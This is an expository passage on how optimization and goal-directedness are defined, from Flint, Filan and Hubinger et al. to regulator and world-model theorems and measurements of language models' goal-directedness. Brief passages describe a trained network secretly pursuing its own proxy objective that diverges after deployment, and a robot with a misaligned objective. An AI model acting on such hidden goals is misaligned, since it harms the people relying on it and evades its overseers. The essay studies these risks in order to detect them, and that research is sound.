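Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), came closer to Flint's view. For both, a system is directed towards a goal if changes within it would compensate for a range of possible disturbances, so that it persists towards the goal. Nagel's example was body temperature. When the air gets colder, blood vessels in the skin narrow and muscles shiver, which keeps the blood at about the same temperature. The body can compensate only within limits, and Nagel defined goal-directedness relative to those limits. Extreme cold can exceed them and kill a person, much as Flint's systems "die" when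 they leave their basins.

### Whether the disturbance clause adds anything

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from everywhere in the basin will still reach it after any disturbance that leaves the system in the basin. For example, changing the guess from 1.41 to 2 halfway through the square-root calculation has the same effect as starting at 2. The reviewer noted that without the clause, the definition is that of an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time. Flint acknowledges the connection.

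The argument holds for a single disturbance but can fail for repeated ones. If someone resets the guess to 1 after every step, the program never gets beyond 1.2, even though 1 is well inside the basin.

The clause also covers disturbances to things the list of states omits. If the states of the valley include only the ball's position and speed, a barrier changes the rules by which the ball moves, not its starting point within the basin. The robot can handle this kind of disturbance, but gravity can't. If possible barriers were added to the list of states, the robot's advantage would show up as a larger basin. So the reviewer is right that robustness to a single disturbance is a matter of basin size, provided the description of the system is complete enough.

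### Things that seem to qualify too easily

Several readers thought the definition was too broad. One cited a metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other. Heat spreads until the whole bar is at the same temperature, from almost any starting pattern and after almost any disturbance. Another asked whether putting a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy would turn the galaxy into a system that optimizes for an even larger black hole.

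Flint discusses a similar case, the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum disorder. Flint argues that nearly all possible arrangements of particles are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is almost as large as the basin, and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The same argument could be made about the bar, since almost all ways of distributing energy among its atoms give a nearly even temperature. But the reader who proposed the bar preferred to count temperature patterns, of which only one is perfectly even. This makes the target tiny and the bar a strong optimizer. The reader defended this choice by arguing that people care about temperatures, not individual atoms. Flint's definition doesn't include a rule for choosing between the two ways of counting.

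A real satellite raises a similar problem. One reader pointed out that the thin air in low orbit gradually slows a satellite until it falls. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the satellite is an optimizing system like the ball in the valley, and small nudges don't stop it from getting there. If the satellite has thrusters to keep it in orbit, the orbit becomes the target and the air becomes the disturbance.

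One can accept all these cases, since Flint already counts a ball rolling downhill and a galaxy with a black hole is not obviously worse. But then we learn rather little about something by calling it an optimizing system. The reviewer made this complaint about the dangers of AI, arguing that bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that keeps warming would also count as optimizing systems, but are very different risks and need different solutions. The reviewer thought that agents differ from such systems because they learn. Unlike a ball, which can only roll down the valley where someone put it, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

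### Solvers and guards that seem to be left out

Other objections concern things that look like optimizers but do not seem to fit the definition. For example, a program could solve the square-root problem by algebra instead of improving a guess. It would set the slope $4x(x^2-2)$ to zero, find the three solutions 0, $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$, and discard 0 because the function is higher there. No guess moves towards a target, so it is unclear what the basin would be.

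One reply is that the program takes the computer's memory from a large set of possible states to a small one. The place where it will store the answer could contain any number before the program runs, but contains $\sqrt{2}$ afterwards. The reader who raised the objection answered that this would make every program with a definite output an optimizer. That seems right, and it is a problem for the definition. A program that copies the stored number 1.41421 into memory does so whatever was there before, including 4, where gradient descent fails. Judged by convergence alone, copying is more robust than gradient descent, even though it doesn't solve anything.

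The rule that the basin must be larger than the target causes a different problem. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once someone moves a piece. The position is never restored after a disturbance, so the basin is no larger than the target, and the AI does not count as optimizing, for the same reason that a rock on a beach does not. This result is odd if the AI can persuade visitors not to touch the board.

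A fuller description of the states could answer this objection. If the states include whether a visitor is reaching for a piece, the AI moves the room from a larger set of states, in which the pieces are in place but may be under threat, to a smaller set in which they are in place and safe. A rock does not do this. The fix is reasonable, but observers must then know what the AI guards against before they can tell that it is optimizing.

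### Replacing the target set with a ranking

A traveller who always wants to go faster has no target set, because at any speed they would still prefer a higher one. Flint gives the example of a person trying to make money and notes that it has the same feature, since a bank balance has no upper limit. Several readers, including the reviewer, therefore proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of states or a function that assigns each state a value. A system would then count as optimizing if it kept moving towards better states despite disturbances. The cyberneticists Heylighen and Joslyn (1991) had already described a goal, in its more general form, as a gradient that makes some states preferable to others, so that control becomes continual improvement.

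The difficulty with rankings is that, whatever a system does, some ranking will place its later states above its earlier ones. Supporters of rankings replied that target sets have the same weakness, because one can call wherever a system ends up its target. Flint's definition avoids this by requiring the target to be small, so a ranking would need a similar restriction.

Simplicity alone is not enough, because the simplest ranking treats every state as equally good, and a rock in an otherwise empty box satisfies it perfectly. The measure sought in the discussion would give the rock a score of zero, and a gas that spreads out to fill its container a score close to zero.

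Yudkowsky's formula comes close to meeting this requirement. If all states are equally good, every outcome is as good as the one reached, so the score is 0 bits. If the ranking favours disorder and all arrangements of the gas are equally likely at baseline, a typical disordered arrangement scores only a bit or two. The traveller's score depends on how unlikely they were to go at least that fast, and doesn't require a top speed. One could compute this score from many starting points, with and without disturbances, and call a system robust if the score stays high throughout. That would combine the ranking from Yudkowsky's definition with Flint's test of whether success was more than luck. It would also reintroduce the baseline distribution, which nobody can calculate for most real systems.

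One of the readers who had argued for rankings eventually preferred to define optimization by the computation a system carries out rather than by outcomes.

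## Optimization as an internal process, and how far success reveals it

In 2018, two years before Flint's essay, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued for looking at the computation. He was criticizing a family of definitions, including Yudkowsky's measure, under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random.

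### A bottle cap and a liver

Without a cap, or with a hole in the cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. The cap makes an otherwise unlikely result very likely, so by this standard it optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan thought this was wrong because a cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizing happened earlier, when someone designed it to keep the water in.

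Filan's other example was a liver. Without one, Filan would be dead and earning nothing, with a much lower bank balance. If the rest of the body stays the same, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do differently to raise the balance further. Judged by results, the liver is close to a perfect optimizer of Filan's bank balance. Filan found it more accurate to say that a liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. Filan later added that a liver may well be an optimizer of something, since it does its jobs reliably and keeps conditions in the body steady, and that the objection was only to calling it an optimizer of a bank balance.

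Yudkowsky has an answer to the bottle cap example. If optimization is a viewpoint that we take on a process because it helps with prediction, we don't need it for a bottle cap, which is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan anticipated this answer but was uneasy about it, because some systems fall short of their goals in complicated ways that anyone with the source code can easily predict, and Filan thought these should still count as optimizers. The answer also helps less with the liver, which has no short mechanical description.

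One reader tried to extend it by arguing that the liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so the simplest good description of the liver mentions health and leaves out the bank balance. But the reader conceded that the simplest description depends on who is describing. For most people it is "keeps the body healthy", while a doctor can list the liver's chemical functions almost as easily and more accurately. Whether the liver optimizes for health would then depend on how much medicine the observer knows.

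Another reader pointed out that optimizers produced both objects, and suggested calling such things "downstream from an optimizer" of whatever they increase. Filan replied that natural selection and the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without them. A third reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which nobody could get off the bottle. The reader thought the real difference was that an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. This criterion is close to Flint's idea of robustness, and it still depends on the cap's success.

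Flint responded by asking about the whole system instead of the part. The system made up of a person, including their liver, and the economy around them tends towards a higher bank balance. Flint compared asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is what really makes it move. Looking at the whole system avoids the absurd conclusion about the liver, but Filan had a practical reason for asking about parts.

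Suppose a programmer trains a neural network to choose actions that earn a high reward. The programmer doesn't know that the trained network works by searching for actions that score well on some measure of its own, which has so far correlated with the reward. If that correlation fails once the network is in use, the network could cause outcomes nobody wanted. Filan wanted a definition that would let someone inspect the network and find the optimization before running it. A definition based on results can't do this directly, because the results come from running the system. A definition based on how hard a system is to predict mechanically can't do it either, because someone with the source code can compute what the system will do.

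Filan gave gradient ascent, the uphill version of the method in Flint's square-root program, as an example of what such an inspection might find. One can tell from the procedure that each step improves the objective a little, at least when the steps are small enough. Filan had no general definition, and wrote in a later review that, to Filan's knowledge, nobody had developed one.

### Defining an optimizer by its search

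In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches for outputs or plans that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They used the bottle cap, which runs no such search, to motivate this internal-process definition. Most image-classifying networks don't run one either, although a training algorithm searched for settings that would make them accurate. Hubinger and colleagues would say that the bottle cap and these networks have been optimized but are not optimizers.

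*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes the objective a system uses in its search from its *behavioural objective*, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because one can always assign a value of 1 to whatever an object in fact does and 0 to everything else. Every object succeeds perfectly at an objective assigned this way, so knowing that it succeeds is not useful.

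If optimization is defined by a program's internal process rather than its success, a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules is not an optimizer. A program that looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score is an optimizer, even if a bug in its scoring makes it lose.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a faulty optimizer, a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. This pleases its owners but does nothing for its objective, because the dirt still exists somewhere else. If outcomes are ranked by how little stuff exists, the cleaning adds nothing to the robot's score on Yudkowsky's measure. Hubinger and colleagues still count the robot as an optimizer, but one with a false belief. That belief matters for predicting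 what the robot will do, because if the robot learns where the dirt goes, it will stop behaving as its owners want. They also allow for optimizers with other defects, including unsound reasoning, too little computing power and irrational ways of making decisions.

The definition is hard to apply. In Flint's square-root program, a programmer could write out the function to minimize and calculate its slope at each step, or could write only the rule for updating the guess, $x(1.4-0.2x^2)$. Both versions make the same guesses, but the second contains no visible objective function, and it is unclear whether it still represents one explicitly. Trained networks are much harder to read. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that it would be difficult to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, both because researchers could not interpret networks well and because "optimizer" had no general and precise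 definition. They also said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for a system to coherently pursue an unsafe objective, which was the behavior that worried them.

### When search pays

If looking inside is so difficult, one might hope that enough success would show what is there. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect search in systems that succeed in very varied circumstances. They measure optimization power in bits, as Yudkowsky does. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the network will face $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search that contributes $x$ bits of its own in every situation, and spread the rest over the $N$ policies. Each situation then receives

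$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. Take $P=1{,}000$, and suppose a search worth 5 bits costs 100 bits to build. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 95 with it, so the search is a waste. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and 14 with it. The search costs the same however many situations there are, but it helps in all of them.

They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Even if we accept the assumptions, success doesn't show that a network is running a search. Raising the training budget to 1,400 bits would give each of the 100 situations 14 bits without any search. An observer who saw only the performance could not tell this network from one that searches. The argument is about what training with a limited budget tends to find, so it lets us guess, but not deduce, what happens inside the network.

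### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is a much older and more famous attempt to deduce something about a system's internals from its success alone. It considers regulators, which respond to disturbances to keep outcomes under control. One example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, and the hunter's brain has to adjust for them so that the shot still hits.

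In their set-up, the system is in one of several states, with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome $z$. They mention that one could define success as reaching a set of good outcomes, but for the theorem they define it as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

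The proof is short. Suppose that in one state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without affecting its success, which leaves exactly one response to each state.

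Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system, because a fixed rule determines the regulator's actions from the system's states. They concluded that building models had gone "from optional to compulsory" for designers of regulators, and that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

The theorem is still very popular, with over 1,700 citations according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, which also notes that people dispute whether the paper shows what it claims. Conant and Ashby themselves point out that a regulator that picks at random among equally good responses can be just as successful without being a model in their sense, so they also require the regulator to be as simple as possible.

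The rule can also be trivial. In a cellar that stays at the same temperature all year, the simplest optimal thermostat never switches anything on. It responds the same way to all weather, and by Conant and Ashby's standard this makes it a model of the weather.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. Suppose a street cleaner can keep the streets clean except on the one day in five when there is a storm. If the cleaner works every day, the streets are clean 80 per cent of the time, and the entropy is about 0.72 bits. If the cleaner stays at home, the streets are always filthy, so the entropy is zero and the idle cleaner counts as the better regulator. When a reader raised a case like this, the reply was that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular, and that one can restate many ordinary tasks in terms of entropy by choosing the outcome variable carefully. That is a fair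 defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help someone who wants to draw conclusions about brains.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper on the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics that Wentworth had seen. People usually take making a model to mean reconstructing the values of a system's variables inside something else, which the theorem does not require. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes a similar complaint about this theorem and a related principle from control theory. Both define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that use no internal model, so Thobani concludes that they provide no evidence that an agent needs one.

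One response is to keep the generality and accept a weaker conclusion, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) do in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. Researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model, but Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. This places the model in the observer's interpretation, roughly where Yudkowsky put optimization, and it would not satisfy Filan.

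Wentworth instead adds conditions that force a regulator to build an internal model. The main one is a bottleneck, as when someone can study a road atlas for an hour and take one page of notes, but learns only afterwards which journey to plan. If there is only one possible journey, the notes can just list the turns. If there are thousands, and any change to the roads would alter the best route for at least one of them, good notes have to contain the whole road network, and the page has no room for anything else. Memorizing the answer can therefore explain success on one task, but not on tasks that nobody could foresee.

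### Decisions that stay good when the world changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this thought into a theorem about agents whose surroundings change, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure failure by *regret*, the expected value of the best possible policy minus the expected value of the agent's policy. Each change is an intervention that directly alters some variable, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with side effects, and who must judge their risks well without first experimenting on them.

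A simple case shows how good decisions reveal knowledge. A mechanic must decide whether to replace a part that is hidden from view. Replacing a working part is as bad as leaving a broken one, so the mechanic should replace the part if it is broken in more than half of the cars. An experimenter breaks the part in a randomly chosen share of the cars and tells the mechanic how large the share is. If the mechanic starts replacing parts when the share passes 37.5 per cent, the experimenter can infer that the part is already broken in 20 per cent of ordinary cars, since $0.375 + 0.625\times 0.2 = 0.5$.

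Richens and Everitt prove that, with enough such mixtures, one can recover the probabilities and causal relations of everything that influences how well the agent does, including things the agent never observes. The recovered model is exact if the agent has no regret. When regret is small, the errors are roughly proportional to it, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

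The theorem's premise is demanding, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. The theorem also excludes tasks where the agent's decision affects the environment on which its success depends, although Richens and Everitt expect that one could remove this restriction. It holds only for "almost all" tasks, and the exceptions include finely balanced cases where a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average. The best decision never depends on that variable, so one can't learn anything about it from the agent's decisions.

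### Reading a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), actions do affect the environment, and the goals vary while the environment stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues use *world model* to mean an approximation of these transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

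A goal in their sense is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs, or else find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal $\psi$ and must satisfy a regret bound:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

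The bound must hold for every goal up to some depth $n$. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. Because the bound is relative to the best possible policy in the environment, an agent can satisfy it while failing most of the time at a very hard goal.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 per cent of attempts, and someone wants to infer this probability from the agent's choices. They give the agent the goal of trying the door ten times and winning a bet on how often it opens. The agent's first action commits it to betting on either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. With $r=2$, the first bet wins only 38 per cent of the time, so an optimal agent chooses the second. With $r=3$, the first bet wins 65 per cent of the time, so the agent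 switches. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which suggests that the door opens about three times in ten. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 30, which gives the probability to within about one percentage point.

An agent that is less than optimal may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ is still at most

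$$|\hat P - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 51, this comes to 0.10 if the agent is optimal, and 0.14 if it achieves only half the attainable success rate. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it satisfies the bound for deep enough goals. But if an event has a probability of 0.01, an optimal agent with depth 51 could be wrong by 0.02, twice the probability itself, so its model need not show whether the event can happen at all.

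Even perfect success reveals whether an agent has a model only if its goals extend beyond the next state. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, nobody can derive even rough bounds on the transition probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and it never has to compare one long series of attempts with another.

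They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals and therefore violated the regret bound. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. However, knowing the environment well does not guarantee that an agent will meet the bound, because it may still plan badly.

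Two of their assumptions were that the agent never randomizes and that it sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always get at least half of the attainable success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. For example, the agent could choose between betting that the door opens once and betting that it stays shut several times in a row. If it bets on one opening over staying shut four times, but on staying shut three times over one opening, the door must open between about 28 and 32 per cent of the time.

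Cifuentes discusses a strange consequence of the extension to hidden states. Even if all the states looked the same to an agent, the theorem would still imply that a sufficiently good agent has a model of how they change. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so moving at random is optimal after the first action, and the agent uses its knowledge only to choose the better bet at the start. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if the agent were penalized for slowness, and that an agent would not need to know the hidden states if the goals referred only to what it can observe.

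### A model, but no search and no goal

Like a success-based definition, the regret bound concerns only how often an agent achieves its goals. But while Cross and colleagues include success in the meaning of optimizing power, the regret bound does not include knowledge of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues had to prove the connection between meeting the bound and having that knowledge, and their result about one-step goals shows that it could have failed to hold.

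The premise also has to include success at many different goals. Beating Mr. G would not by itself show that Kasparov had a model of chess, because someone who had memorized the right moves for that one game would also have won. The proof requires far fewer goals than the full set in the regret bound, but it still requires a series of them for each probability recovered.

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy is any rule that gives an action for each goal and history, however the agent arrives at it. In principle, it could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every case. The theorem would apply to the table, and one could read the transition probabilities from its entries. But the table would not search for anything, so it would not be an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues,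 just as a bottle cap is not.

The agent's goal does not follow either, because it is one of the inputs. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inferring what an agent wants means deriving its goal from a model and its policy. Their method derives the model from the policy and the goal. An experimenter could use it without access to the network's internals, just by asking for the agent's first move before letting it act. But the experimenter has to supply every goal, so the answers would not show whether the network also had a measure of its own, which was what Filan wanted to find out.

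## Success as the product of aim, capability and reach

The separate-factors view explains a system's success by its aims, abilities and circumstances together. The main difficulty is measuring its aims without also measuring its abilities.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does not separate the two. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. The paper defines a system as goal-directed towards a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, to the extent that one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it optimizes that function.

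In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with a block of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. To predict what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, they assume that it chooses action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(s,d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(s,d')}}.$$

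This is the Boltzmann rule that Cross and colleagues apply to states of the world, with every action starting out equally likely. The number $\beta$ is how strongly the mouse favours the better action, and at zero it moves at random. The observer picks the $\beta$ that best fits the real mouse and compares the resulting predictions with random guessing among the $n$ possible actions:

$$\text{score}=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right].$$

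Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ also gives 80 per cent, and the average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50. For a coin toss the average is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.

Because $\beta$ can vary, an imperfect mouse can still count as goal-directed, but its score falls when its performance does. MacDermott and colleagues made an agent in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge choose at random on a share of its moves. As they raised the share from 10 to 90 per cent, the score fell towards zero. An optimal agent's score also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. More ways of behaving would then succeed, so success was weaker evidence of an aim. For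 much the same reason, Yudkowsky's measure gives fewer bits for a larger target.

Two mice can reach the cheese equally often, four times in five, but fail for different reasons. The first always knows where the cheese is, but is not very interested and wanders off every fifth time. The second is desperate for cheese, but has a cold and misjudges the direction every fifth time. If the observer records only where the cheese was and where the mouse went, both mice score 0.19. If the observer also records what each mouse smelled, the second mouse's score rises to 0.69, because it always goes where it smells cheese, while the first mouse's score stays at 0.19. But this requires knowing where the errors occur, and nobody can yet list a language model's errors of perception and reasoning in this way.

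Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind equate goal-directedness with performance. The objection only partly applies to this measure, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is unlikely to be accidental, and they show how to make the score negative instead. But mediocre performance does lower the score, whether it comes from a lack of interest or, as in the first scoring of the mouse with a cold, from a lack of skill.

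### A mouse without cheese, and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure has to distinguish being aimed at a goal from having the capacity to reach it. They first take the cheese out of the maze. No route is then better than any other, so a mouse that searches every corner for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. Next they replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, so the best it could do is the same as what it would do at random. In another variant the mouse is back, but both directions lead to the same black hole.

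MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If every action has the same utility, the rule above makes all actions equally likely whatever $\beta$ is, so its predictions are no better than guessing. The stone therefore scores zero for seeking cheese, as it should. These results do not support the conclusion Rajcic and Søgaard draw from the mouse without cheese, that the definition is too permissive because any system would be goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. They acknowledge the proof, but point out that zero is also the highest score available in that situation, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed.

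The case better supports the opposite objection, that the measure seems too strict. The mouse that searches every corner also scores zero, although it would go straight to the cheese if there were any. MacDermott and colleagues, however, treat the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, zero is the right score for both the mouse and the stone. An observer has to put the cheese back and watch again to tell them apart.

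### Dividing by what the system could have achieved

Everitt and colleagues try to take ability out of the measure altogether. Let $R$ be the result of a task, such as the height of a tower. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{attainable}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

All three results are averages. $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{attainable}}$ is the best result possible for a system with the same relevant capabilities. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence divides success by the resources used, whereas this one divides it by the success the system was capable of.

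Suppose a system has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and two blocks picked at random from the set give 15 centimetres on average. One system measures blocks well enough to reach 18 centimetres but only reaches 17, so its score is $(17-15)/(18-15)=2/3$. Another measures so badly that it could reach at most 16 centimetres, and it does, so its score is $(16-15)/(16-15)=1$. The second system is fully goal-directed, although its tower is a centimetre lower.

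One can rearrange the definition as a product:

$$R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}=\mathrm{GD}\times(R_{\text{attainable}}-R_{\text{random}}).$$

The gain over chance equals the system's aim times the gain that its ability and the available blocks allow. For the first system this is $2/3\times 3=2$ centimetres, and for the second it is $1\times 1=1$ centimetre. The equation is true by definition, but an experiment can test whether aim, measured this way, is a stable trait. If it is, a system should get similar aim scores on different tasks.

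Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could, in theory, handle cases like the stone. A stone can do no better than chance, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the score is undefined. The same is true of the mouse in the maze without cheese. An undefined score seems better than zero, because a capable system that ignored the goal would also score zero.

### Eight models and a few blocks

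Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, and models could measure without limit. Each model attempted every task 30 times each with three, four and five blocks.

To find out what a model was capable of, they simulated 10,000 towers using its errors from the separate height-estimation test. For each tower, they added some of these errors to the true block heights and chose the two blocks that now looked tallest. The average true height of these towers was the attainable result, meaning the height the model would reach if it measured as carefully while building as it did when measuring was its only task.

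With three blocks, even perfect measurement would add only 1.25 centimetres to the average height of a random tower, and with five blocks only 2.5. Because the gap between chance and perfection is so narrow, small errors in the averages can shift the score considerably.

The other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers move by move, while one action in five went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all this with measuring.

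Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a suboptimal tower without doing so.

Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also imperfect at the combined task, but their goal-directedness scores were very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

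The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was similar in a further test, where a tower collapsed at a certain height and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below what it could have achieved. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that discouragement was also the more reliable influence on five models of a similar age. Telling a model that its task was meaningless reduced the effort and quality of its answers, as rated by another language model. Incentives such as a promised reward of $1,000 had mixed effects.

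All these models were superseded long ago, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the method works for any model and any task that can be divided into parts.

### Whether the remainder is really aim

The score treats any shortfall that the separate tests do not explain as a lack of aim. This assumes that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model is careless even when measuring a single block, the estimate of its capability will be too low and the estimate of its goal-directedness too high. A model that was equally careless on every task would score 1.

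The model must also understand how the parts fit together, since otherwise a poor result could reflect bad planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. In three of the four tasks, though, the researchers had to add a nudge so that all the models would realize their first arrangement might not be the best.

Another possible explanation is that language models often get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation, although it did reduce Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some conditions.

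Even if all these assumptions hold, one could dispute the word "aim". Giving each step of a long job the care it deserves is arguably a skill, and we often call people who lack it disorganized rather than unmotivated. If this skill counts as one of the model's capabilities, the attainable height drops to the height the model reached, and its score rises to 1. The boundary between aim and ability therefore depends on which abilities the experimenter chooses to test separately.

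Aim and ability may also be hard to separate because they tend to go together. Nahum and colleagues asked their models to rate tasks for interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. The first three ratings formed a factor they called "want", and the other two formed a factor they called "able". The correlation between the factors was 0.66. These are only self-reports, but they give no reason to assume that aim and ability vary independently.

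### Traits that can be too strong

In the product above, more aim and more ability always mean more success, but a system can have too much or too little of some other traits. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls these traits *propensities* and distinguishes them from capabilities, where more is always better. One of its examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1 per cent chance, so both miss the best option even if their arithmetic is perfect.

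They model the probability of success as

$$P=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$\theta$ is the strength of the model's propensity, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task. The first $\sigma$ is close to 1 if the propensity is well above the lower end, and the second is close to 1 if it is well below the upper end. $a$ sets how sharply success falls off outside the range, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If there is no upper end, only the first $\sigma$ remains, and the result is a standard formula for how ability affects success on a test.

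Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied this to six families of language models, shifting their propensities in both directions. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

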